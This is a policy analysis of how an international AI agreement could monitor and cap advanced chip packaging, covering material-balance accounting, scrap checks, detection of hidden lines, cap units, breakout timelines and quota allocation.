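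Article VI of the draft covers chip production. A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of HBM and logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new AI chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Production would halt at any plant where tracking wasn't feasible, so operators would have a strong reason to cooperate. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex.

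For packaging, the annex would have to define which lines it covers, what operators must count and when, how large a discrepancy leads to an investigation, and who sees the figures. Other parts of the draft already limit these choices. The draft requires monitoring of any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Read literally, that includes a tray of 17 finished H100s, so almost every packaging plant would have to declare its storeroom. The draft also requires 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, which a plant that ships thousands a day could give only by filing a standing schedule.

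### What the operator would declare

A line that processes 10,000 wafers per month, with 15 packages per wafer, starts 150,000 packages a month. If each package holds two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, the line needs 300,000 logic dies and 1.2 million HBM stacks monthly.

The operator would declare the line's location, floor plan, machines and capacity. It would also give a parts list for every product, so that inspectors could calculate how many dies and memory stacks a given number of packages contains.

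A declaration is useful even if it is false. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that detailed lies are easier to disprove than vague ones. Syria, for instance, told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the barite's purpose as acid filtration.

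Inspectors could check the declared capacity against the machines. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* using floor area or the number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips a plant could make. For a packaging line, bonding machines would be a better guide. The line in the example has to place 1.5 million dies and stacks a month, or about 2,100 an hour running nonstop. If its machines could place twice as many, inspectors would ask why the line had the extra capacity.

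### Counting from delivery to shipment

The first count covers the parts that arrive. The foundry and the memory maker each record what they send, and the packager records what it receives. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares such records for nuclear material and sends governments the results twice a year. Reporting twice a year would be too slow for chips, because the example line starts 900,000 packages in six months. A monthly comparison would be more useful.

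Parts that are not needed yet would go into sealed storage. Each seal would have a unique identifier, and inspectors would not have to recount what is behind a seal that is still intact. This would suit die banks, where logic dies can wait for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works this way, with more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras and about 400 radiation and other sensors, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

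The next count is at the bonding machine. The measures Baker describes for chip plants include instruments on the machines that record their output. The inspectorate would need its own counter or camera, because the operator controls the machine's log. It could test the counter by running a known number of dummy dies past it.

Each package should get its serial number at this point, before anyone tests it. If operators numbered only the packages that passed, the failures would have no individual records. The serial number would link each package to its dies and HBM stacks, and later to the server that contains it.

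The operator scans each finished package at the exit, and inspectors X-ray a random sample to confirm the contents. If 1% of the packages differ from their declared contents, a sample of 230 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% differ, inspectors need a sample of about 2,300 for the same chance. The required sample depends on the share of false packages and hardly at all on the size of the shipment, so a large plant needs only slightly more checks than a small one. Inspectors must choose the sample themselves. Baker suggests a minimum holding period between a chip's arrival at a site and its departure, so that an operator can't always claim that the requested chips have just left.

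Inspectors would need counts from inside the packaging plant, because a finished AI chip fits in a coat pocket and checks at the gate would not be enough. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet monitors lived beside some of each other's missile plants and checked what left, without going inside. They could ignore anything too small to hold a missile.

### The material balance

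To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors also need to know what remains in the plant. Nuclear accountants use a material balance:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − scrap − closing stock

The IAEA calculates "material unaccounted for" (MUF) as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB and PE are the physical stocks at the beginning and end of the accounting period, X is everything added and Y is everything removed, including scrap.

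Suppose the example line has a 98% yield and holds about two months' supply of HBM, some loose and some already in unfinished packages. Its account for one month might be:

| Entry | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,500,000 |
| Received from memory makers | 1,200,000 |
| Shipped in 147,000 good packages | 1,176,000 |
| Removed in 3,000 scrapped packages | 24,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 2,500,000 |
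| Closing stock that inspectors count | 2,488,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 12,000 |

The missing 12,000 stacks are 1% of the month's deliveries, enough for 1,500 packages. The same loss every month would supply 18,000 packages a year. Even if each package were only as powerful as an H100, one month's worth would have over 90 times the computing power of the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored sites.

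A 1% tolerance, as in the US rule on HBM shipments, would therefore be too loose for this purpose. If TSMC used all of its estimated capacity at the end of 2026 to make packages like these, 1% would be 234,000 packages a year.

The annex could set a much tighter limit because packaging lines handle dies and HBM stacks, which can be counted. A plant that dissolves and purifies plutonium has to measure liquids and powders, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in the plant's material balance. At a site that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the agency expects no difference between the records and the physical count, and it investigates any it finds.

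Mistakes will still happen, especially in the closing count. The missing stacks are less than half a per cent of the stock in the example, and the line can't stop for a week while inspectors count everything. Instead, the operator could freeze its records at a time the inspectors choose, and the inspectors could then look for randomly selected batches. They should also keep a running total of the monthly differences, because honest errors tend to go in both directions and partly cancel out, while repeated theft accumulates. A monthly loss of 0.1% is only 150 packages, but that becomes 1,800 over a year.

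### Why inspectors must verify the scrap

An operator could divert chips by recording good packages as failures, and the account would still balance. At the yields of 98% to 99% that TSMC reports, the example line would have 1,500 to 3,000 failures a month. As under the US rule on HBM, an operator that achieved 99% but reported 98% could keep the difference, which here is 1,500 good packages a month, and the reported yield would not look wrong.

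Inspectors therefore need to see the failed packages. If the plant had reported working packages as failures, either the scrap store would be short because they had been removed, or a test would reveal them there. If half of the 3,000 reported failures actually worked, a random sample of ten would include at least one working package 99.9% of the time. This is much easier than looking for 1,500 missing packages among everything the line made.

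The draft agreement already counts broken or defective AI chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and it bars anyone from salvaging their parts without permission. Applied to packaging, this rule would keep about 24,000 HBM stacks a month in defective packages on record. Some of the stacks might still work, because a package can fail when only one of its parts is faulty.

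Failed packages should stay whole until inspectors have counted them. If an operator crushed them first, inspectors would have to estimate the number from fragments. Accounts quickly become less precise once material is no longer in a standard form. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for separate waste stores. Engineers sometimes need to cut a package open to find out why it failed, so the annex should let them do so and return the pieces under the same serial number.

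Storage would be manageable, since 3,000 packages a month is 36,000 a year. The operator could destroy them in front of inspectors or, as Baker suggests for old chips, keep them until they are obsolete. A new process with a yield of 80% would need ten times as much storage.

### Checking the packager against other companies

A company that falsifies one record may forget that someone else has a copy. The value of the second copy depends on who keeps it:

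| What inspectors check | Who else has a record | How independent that record is |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies received | The foundry | Not independent when TSMC packages its own dies |
| HBM stacks received | The memory maker | Independent at TSMC, but not when Samsung packages its own HBM |
| Interposer wafers started | An outside interposer maker, if there is one | Not independent at TSMC |
| Good packages shipped | The chip designer or server assembler | Fairly independent |
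| Packages scrapped | Usually nobody | Inspectors have to make their own count |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best check on TSMC, because TSMC buys it from companies in other countries. To make 1,500 extra packages a month, at eight stacks each, TSMC would need 12,000 extra stacks, and the memory makers would have records of the sales.

In China, these records would protect against a dishonest company but not a dishonest government. CXMT makes the memory, SMIC makes the logic dies and SJ Semiconductor makes many of the packages, and the government could order all three to report matching false figures. American inspectors would therefore want their own counters at all three companies. China could raise a similar objection to records from Micron, TSMC's Arizona plants and Amkor once the United States has a more complete supply chain.

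*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates inspection and continuous monitoring of chip fabrication plants (fabs), including inventory audits, as highly feasible and possible in under a year. That rating is an expert judgement about fabs, and no government appears to have tried fully metering a packaging line.

### Existing chips and their later use

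Even a perfect meter would count only chips that pass through it after it starts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips governments would still have to find. The data cover 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million to particular companies. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. That is more than 50 times the yearly loss in the example, so a new agreement would have to include a search for existing chips as well as metering of new ones.

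A packaging meter also can't show how a chip is used after it leaves the plant. The same accelerator can be used to answer customers' questions or to help train a prohibited model. The draft covers chip use in a separate article on data centres, where inspectors might use cameras, power measurements, limits on the links between chips, or repeat runs of declared work. The packaging records would give them a list of serial numbers to look for.

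### How visible an undeclared line would be

The most serious limitation is that inspectors can meter only the lines they know about. The nuclear agency's early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite them. Governments then gave the agency broader powers to investigate other sites, and Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system where states have accepted it.

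An undeclared packaging line would leave several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What could reveal a line | Main weakness | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Construction, cleanrooms and deliveries | A line can fit inside an existing plant | Low |
| Tools | Orders for bonding, plating and inspection machines | Makers of phone and memory chips buy similar machines | Medium |
| HBM | Stacks that no declared line receives | Old stockpiles, and chips that don't use HBM | High |
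| Staff | Engineers, technicians and suppliers who know about it | A small site employs few people | Medium |

Satellites are better at finding data centres than packaging lines. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a fab has shut down. A packaging line has no such distinctive sign, so these would be weak evidence that one in a shared building had closed. Inspectors would need to seal or remove its machines.

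They would learn more from tool orders. The draft treats advanced packaging machines as AI chip manufacturing equipment, and both the United States and China would have to approve any sale or transfer of them. Wasil and colleagues also propose searching customs and financial records for unusual purchases. These methods would work less well for machines that a country makes itself, as China increasingly does, or that it bought before the agreement.

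HBM is the strongest evidence of a hidden line. In China, where HBM is scarce, missing memory could expose even a line of 1,000 wafers per month. Such a line would stand out less in the world's total. With the example's packages, it would need 1.44 million stacks a year, about 3% of the 47 million in Nvidia's expected 2026 output at eight stacks per chip. Careful accounts at a few memory makers should still reveal it. A line of 100 wafers per month would use only 0.3%, yet it could start 18,000 packages a year, as many as the 1% loss from the example's larger line.

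Stockpiles complicate the search. Epoch AI thinks Huawei had 2.8 million memory stacks left at the start of 2026, which could supply a line of 1,000 wafers per month for almost two years. If a government hid such a stock when the agreement began, tracking new deliveries would not expose a line that used it. To find hidden stocks of memory stacks or logic dies, inspectors would need to reconstruct past purchases and compare them with the chips already made.

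Workers could also report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people shared $83 million after a case against Merrill Lynch. An agreement could offer whistleblowers similar rewards and protection abroad. But a state could keep workers from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest interviewing workers regularly.

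Inspectors would then have to visit a suspected site before the machines were gone, because chips leave no trace comparable to the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors can find by wiping a surface. The draft provides for such visits, called challenge inspections, but the Executive Council must approve them. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus. Unless the annex or another article prevented it, either country might be able to delay an inspection on its own territory long enough to clear a building.

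A line making hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year would probably be hard to hide for long, but one making tens of thousands could escape notice if it already had memory and dies. Scher and Thiergart consider it very difficult to build an entire chip supply chain in secret. A packaging line alone, however, needs no lithography machine from ASML, the only maker of the most advanced ones, and it can use dies and memory from known plants. Its secrecy therefore depends on how well inspectors watch those plants.

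### Trade secrets

Companies would object that a meter reveals too much. The counts would show TSMC's true capacity, the yield of each product and the number of chips each customer was getting. A rival could use the yields to judge how far behind it was. An investor who saw Nvidia's weekly volume could predict its revenue. Taiwan's secrecy laws and China's fear of further US restrictions would also be obstacles.

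Under arms control agreements, hosts usually escort inspectors, control where they travel, and may supply or examine their equipment. Inspectors check that nobody has tampered with it. Chemical weapons inspectors begin with a tour, prepare a plan for the site, and inspect the plant and its records. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a small group of experts from each country check chip designs under strong information security. The same approach could work for packaging.

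The annex could limit what inspectors see as well as who can serve as one. Cameras could cover the storerooms and the points where parts enter and leave each machine, and screens could hide the rest. The technical body could keep the detailed figures to itself and tell governments only the total output and whether each account balanced. It could delay those totals by three months to make them less useful to investors.

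Yield is harder to protect because it is one of the most sensitive figures and the one inspectors most need to judge the scrap. They could accept a declared range for each product and open the exact records only when the number of failures fell outside it. But a wide range would let an operator hide good packages as failures, as in the example. Sampling the scrap would be better, since inspectors can test whether a package works without learning why other packages failed. They would still have to count the failures, and anyone who knew that number and the total could calculate the yield, so at least a few inspectors would have to know it.

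Nuclear history gives some reason to think governments would accept this. Almost all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The comparison is imperfect, because a packaging plant's secrets can be worth billions to a competitor, and because governments accepted nuclear inspections out of fear of nuclear war. Baker doubts that they yet fear AI enough to accept equally burdensome checks.

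### Does concentration make tracking feasible?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because packaging, HBM and lithography machines have so few suppliers, an agreement could track every new AI chip it covers, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

Weekly visits to 20 packaging sites would add up to 1,040 inspections a year, compared with about 2,900 a year by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2019 and 2020. A few permanent inspectors at each site would be a modest cost for an industry with revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

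Even if there are only a few packaging sites, their owners may misreport what they produce. Concentration can also weaken cross-checks when one company makes both the dies and the packages. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine the main difficulties for a packaging meter, which are legal, commercial and sovereignty problems and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

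The number of sites will also grow. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a similar scale or yield, but Intel plans volume production of its largest packages in 2027, and new plants from Amkor and JCET should open in 2028. The nuclear agency publishes guidelines for designing facilities that are easier and cheaper to inspect. Packagers could likewise make these plants easier to inspect by leaving room for counters, sealed stores and cameras while the plants are still under construction.

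## How packaging output could be capped

Governments could measure the output of packaging lines without capping it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found production caps in only two. These are the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for governments to be able to pause the largest AI training runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also lists a maximum number of chips among the rules that inspectors could verify at chip plants.

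None of these proposals sets a number or chooses packaging as the place to apply the cap.

### The two clauses in the draft agreement

Article VI of the draft requires a plant to stop making AI chips if tracking isn't feasible there or nobody has set it up. Production can restart once the Coalition Technical Body declares the tracking acceptable. A packaging plant whose operator refused meters would therefore have to stop, however few chips it made.

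A separate clause lets the Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to prevent "breakout", in which a party leaves the agreement and develops superintelligence before anyone can stop it. A party with a large stock of chips, or the capacity to make them quickly, could do this faster.

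The halt is mandatory, while the annual limit is optional. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block a limit.

Scher and colleagues worry more about production capacity than about existing chips, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. They are especially concerned that a country might join an agreement, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

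Another option is to ban all production of new AI chips. This would reduce the risk of diversion, but it would also give up the benefits of new chips for permitted work. Inspectors would still have to visit plants to check that they had closed or switched to other products.

### What a cap should count

A cap could apply to wafers per month, finished packages, HBM stacks or total computing performance. Three generations of Nvidia chips show how differently these units behave:

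| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages per wafer | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| 8-bit operations per second, per package | 1.98 quadrillion | About 5 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion |
| HBM stacks in use | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second, per wafer | 63 quadrillion | 80 quadrillion | 210 quadrillion |

The H100's speed and bandwidth come from Nvidia's datasheet, and Rubin's come from Nvidia specifications that Wccftech reproduced. The B200's speed is inferred from Tom's Hardware, which puts Rubin's training performance at 3.5 times that of the previous generation.

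The packages-per-wafer figures are geometric estimates for square interposers, before yield losses. The H100 estimate uses the total area of its silicon, without the gaps between dies. The B200 estimate uses the 3.3-reticle interposer described in *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors*. The Rubin estimate uses an analyst's figure of about four reticles, reported in *Nvidia's unannounced R100 AI GPUs reportedly coming in late 2025* before Nvidia had settled the design.

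The Rubin estimate may be too high. According to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), Morgan Stanley forecast 5.4 million Nvidia chips and demand for 595,000 wafers in 2026, or about nine chips per wafer, though some of the wafers were for other products.

The next table shows how much more computing power a company could have produced under each kind of cap by switching from H100s to Rubins:

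| Fixed cap on | Computing power with Rubin, compared with H100 |
|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 3.3 times |
| Finished packages | 8.8 times |
| HBM stacks | 5.5 times |
| Total computing performance | No change |

With nine Rubins per wafer instead of 12, the first figure would be 2.5.

A cap on wafers per month would have worked fairly well for one generation. The B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's performance, but half as many fit on a wafer, so performance per wafer rose by 26%. Rubin then increased it 2.6-fold. Its package also has two compute dies, but SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC makes them on its newer 3 nm process. The cap would therefore have needed a large cut when Rubin arrived. It would also need converting for packaging done on panels, and it would barely restrict Intel's EMIB.

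A cap could limit the number of **finished packages**, which are easy to count, but designers can put more into each one. In April 2026 TrendForce relayed rumours that Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra package would have four compute dies and 16 HBM stacks, along with a newspaper report that manufacturers were still planning for two dies. Under a package cap, Nvidia could have doubled its permitted computing power by choosing the larger design. According to Shilov, TSMC expects the largest packages of 2029 to have 48 times as many compute transistors as high-end packages had in 2024. At that pace, the number of transistors allowed by a fixed package cap could more than double every year.

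A cap on the number of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks would be easier to verify, because memory makers keep independent records of their stacks. But each stack supports more computing than it used to. Total memory bandwidth would have been a better unit, because performance per unit of bandwidth rose by only about a third from the H100 to Rubin. Designers could still respond to a bandwidth cap by pairing faster processors with less memory, and the cap would miss chips without HBM.

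**Total performance** is closest to what governments want to limit, but they would have to specify how to measure it. Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H100 with 8-bit numbers, but only about four times as fast with 16-bit numbers. BIS's performance score takes the highest result across number lengths, so it would count Rubin's 8-bit speed in full.

Even a fixed performance cap would not hold AI capabilities constant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve, so their draft also restricts research.

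The most practical cap would limit total performance and convert that limit into a number of packages for each approved design. A quota equivalent to one million H100s would allow a line to make about 396,000 B200s or 113,000 Rubins. Inspectors would count packages, and a laboratory would test samples to confirm each design's performance.

### How low the draft's limit might be

The draft aims to replace old chips and expand modestly, which could mean a very low limit. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If each lasted five years, about four million would need replacing annually. Replacing them one-for-one with Rubins would take roughly 29,000 wafers per month at a 98% yield, or 22% of TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2026.

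But that would replace old chips with much faster ones. If the existing chips all performed like H100s, 457,000 Rubins a year would replace the lost computing power, and making them would take only about 3,200 wafers per month, or 2.5% of TSMC's capacity. The true figure would be higher because many existing chips are faster than the H100, but even if it were two or three times as high, most CoWoS lines would be idle.

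So the parties would have to decide whether "replacement" refers to the number of chips or their performance. The choice changes the limit almost ninefold in this example.

### When a packaging cap reduces output

A packaging cap affects output only if it is lower than what the supply of logic dies and HBM already allows. Suppose supply grows as follows, in millions of packages a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
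|---|---|---|
| Logic dies are enough for | 6 | 9 |
| HBM is enough for | 7 | 10 |
| Packaging lines could process | 8 | 12 |
| Output without a cap | 6 | 9 |
| Output with a cap of 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Output with a cap of 5 | 5 | 5 |

A cap of seven million has no effect in the first year, because logic dies run out first. In the second year it reduces output by two million. Governments might easily agree to such a cap because it wouldn't reduce output at first, but a lack of objections wouldn't prove that it works.

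The cap also leaves a surplus of logic dies. In the second year, the surplus is four million dies, enough, at two dies each, for two million packages beyond the cap. The foundry could make phone chips instead, but a party planning to leave the agreement could store the dies, so a packaging cap also needs a limit on die stocks.

The effect of a modest packaging cap would have changed within months in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter but 83% to 86% in each later quarter. A 10% cut would have reduced their output in the first quarter. By the fourth quarter, part of the cut might have removed unused capacity, although other customers were using some of the capacity these four did not use.

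Other inputs may now limit AI chip production more than packaging does. Chiam and colleagues described the packaging shortage as easing in March 2026, while 3 nm wafers were scarce. TrendForce reported that in August, TSMC's head of advanced packaging named memory and substrates as the bottlenecks. Freezing packaging capacity at today's level would therefore probably do little to limit production in the first year, but would do more as the other shortages ended.

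### Limiting capacity or limiting output

The draft's annual limit is meant to prevent excess production capacity, but it restricts only production. A party could comply by running its lines at a quarter of their capacity, then quadruple output after withdrawing. The draft's controls on tool transfers would slow the construction of new lines but wouldn't remove machines already in place.

A cap on installed capacity would deal with this directly. Inspectors could check it by counting machines, and if the excess machines were gone, an operator could not quickly restore the capacity. However, operators can make existing lines more productive without adding machines, by raising yields, switching to denser products, or converting the lines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CoWoS-S capacity would move to CoWoS-L for the Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

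A capacity cap would also need an agreed starting figure. Epoch AI's methodology puts capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026, while other estimates run up to 140,000. A freeze based on outside estimates could be off by about 50%, so governments would need TSMC's own figures.

Companies that knew a freeze was coming would have a reason to build quickly before it started. Something similar happened with HBM. In the last quarter of 2024, just before the US controls took effect, about 36% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four large American chip designers. The share fell to 15% in the next quarter. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to Chinese stockpiling. Governments could discourage a rush by basing the freeze on capacity at an earlier date.

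An agreement would probably need both an output cap, to control the supply of new chips, and a capacity cap, to limit what a party could make if it left. Inspectors could seal surplus machines instead of destroying them, but a party that left could break the seals in a day.

### How quickly a party could exceed a cap

The time a party needs to produce additional chips depends mostly on whether it already has spare packaging machines. Chen reported in July 2026 that packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive. If installation and testing took one month, which is optimistic, and packaging took two, the first additional chips would be ready 10 to 12 months after the tools were ordered.

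Take a party that keeps to an output cap of 10,000 wafers per month and makes packages like Rubin. With 12 packages per wafer and a 98% yield, it produces 117,600 a month. It then leaves the agreement and tries to double its output:

| Starting position | First extra packages | Extra packages in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Idle machines, with stored dies and HBM | After 2 months | 1.18 million |
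| Idle machines, but no stored parts | After 5 months | 820,000 |
| No idle machines | After 10–12 months | At most 235,000 |

The second row assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip, the lag used in Epoch AI's projection of Huawei's output. It also assumes that logic and memory plants can supply the extra parts.

The party could make at least five times as many extra chips in the first year with idle machines and stored parts as it could by ordering new machines, and at least 3.5 times as many with idle machines alone. The 1.18 million packages in the first row would have as much computing power as about 10 million H100s, so even a small idle line could matter.

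Stored dies and HBM save three months if the machines are ready. They save less time if the party has to wait for machines, because it can make the parts during the wait. But if its logic and memory plants are already at full capacity, a stockpile may be the only way to supply the new line. Nvidia's die bank of H100 wafers in 2023 was a lawful stockpile of this kind. Finished chips can also accumulate. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

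TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years, which suggests how fast a party could expand after the first year. If capacity doubled every year, 10,000 wafers per month would become 80,000 in three years. Few others could match this pace, because TSMC had years of experience, willing toolmakers and customers who paid in advance. A government trying to expand quickly might spend more freely, but toolmakers in other countries could refuse to supply it.

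A packaging cap does little about the chips a party already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with existing AI chips might break out of an agreement quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled supply chain could take a decade or more. Their proposal nonetheless keeps chips and factories, and relies on inspections and the threat of enforcement.

### Who would get the quota

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an alliance of chip-producing countries divide a global total among countries or blocs, which would license their own manufacturers. They compare this to OPEC's oil quotas and to the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate use. Governments could adjust the chip quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

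OPEC members have often produced more than they agreed to, and companies under a chip quota might do the same. Those that did could be fined, lose their licences or be cut off from supplies. These penalties would work if a company's government wanted to enforce the cap, but less well if it had approved the extra production.

Dividing the quota between the United States and China would be the hardest part. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Nvidia's annual output at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000. If the two countries agreed to a total of six million a year, a split in proportion to those figures would give Huawei about 220,000, a quarter of what it makes now. An equal split would give each country three million, so Nvidia would have to cut its output by 87% while Huawei could more than triple its own.

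China would probably reject the first division, and the United States would probably reject the second. Unequal limits have worked before, but not permanently. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan accepted this, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw.

The parties would also have to decide whose quota a chip uses. If each chip counted against the quota of the place where it was packaged, Taiwan would hold most of the world's quota for chips that American companies design. If it counted against the quota of the designer's country, the United States would hold most of the quota and Taiwan would have little control over its own factories. US policy already treats manufacturing capacity as something countries compete for. Exporters who want to sell H200s to China must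 show that the sales won't reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

Within a country, quotas based on past output would protect the largest company. Nvidia used an estimated 58.5% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. An auction would be more open to newcomers, but Nvidia could probably outbid most of them. Governments could reserve part of the quota for small designers, as long as they checked that the designers weren't buying for someone else.

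### Effects on other chips

A cap on CoWoS wafers could do the most harm to chips it wasn't meant to limit, because AI companies could outbid most other customers for the scarcer wafers. Networking chips and some general-purpose processors use the same lines. Longport's *NVIDIA Computex Preview* cites supply-chain reports that TSMC is setting aside more CoWoS-R capacity for Nvidia's Vera processor, which is not an AI accelerator.

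Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have little effect on other products because inspectors can recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. Their draft also does not restrict sales of other advanced chips between parties. A cap on the performance of AI packages would fit this approach much better than a cap on wafers.

Scientific computing would be hard to exempt from a cap. Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 33 trillion operations per second at 64-bit precision, which many physics simulations need, but it can also train AI models. An inspector at the packaging line can't tell which purpose a chip will serve. Governments could give research centres their own quota, but would then have to check how the centres used the chips.

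### Who would lose money

Taiwan would lose revenue, but it might not lose the most. Epoch AI estimates what the four large designers spent on components in 2025:

| Component | Spending in 2025 | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $31.5 billion | Mostly South Korean |
| CoWoS packaging | $8.3 billion | TSMC |
| Logic dies | $7.0 billion | TSMC |
| Other parts | $5.3 billion | Various |

If a cap had halved these companies' output that year, TSMC would have lost about $7.7 billion in packaging and logic sales, and memory makers would have lost almost $16 billion. The losses would be larger now, because component spending had reached $17.4 billion a quarter by the end of 2025.

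Some suppliers could recover part of what they would lose under a cap. Memory makers could switch from HBM to ordinary memory, which was about as profitable in early 2026. TSMC could sell wafers to the phone and PC makers that AI companies had outbid, but its packaging lines would have fewer other uses.

American chip designers have the most revenue at stake. Nvidia's data centre business alone took in about $194 billion in its latest fiscal year, nearly four times what all four designers spent on components in 2025.

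A cap would also raise prices as long as demand stayed high. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Higher prices would reduce manufacturers' losses, as they do for oil producers, and pass more of the cost to customers. Universities and small companies would be among the first to be priced out. The draft's ban on large training runs would reduce demand, but probably not by enough to offset a very low cap, because people would still want to run existing models.

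Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would be expensive for industry and financial markets, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the cost. People who think the risk is far smaller will find this unconvincing, and could reasonably prefer to monitor production first and cap it only if the danger became clearer.

Governments could compensate companies for revenue lost under a cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less. Epoch AI puts the price of CoWoS-L at $17,000 per wafer, so replacing all the packaging revenue lost by idling a line of 10,000 wafers per month would cost about $2 billion a year. Governments could afford that, but it wouldn't cover the much larger losses of memory makers and chip designers.

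### The incentive to build elsewhere

A cap that applied only to TSMC would move work to its competitors. When the US government signalled that it would allow H200 sales to China, Nvidia went to Amkor to package the chips, according to Chiam and colleagues. Intel's EMIB packaging technology is another alternative. The cap would therefore have to apply to the chips regardless of which company packaged them.

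A cap would raise chip prices, which could also encourage countries outside the agreement to make chips. The draft tries to prevent this with a presumption that parties will refuse to sell those countries AI chips or the machines to make them. Countries that joined could still buy chips, which gives them a reason to accept the limits. Refusing sales would be effective against a country starting from nothing, because besides packaging it would need logic dies and HBM from the few companies that make them. It would do less to restrain China if China withdrew, since Chinese companies already make logic dies and HBM and do advanced packaging.
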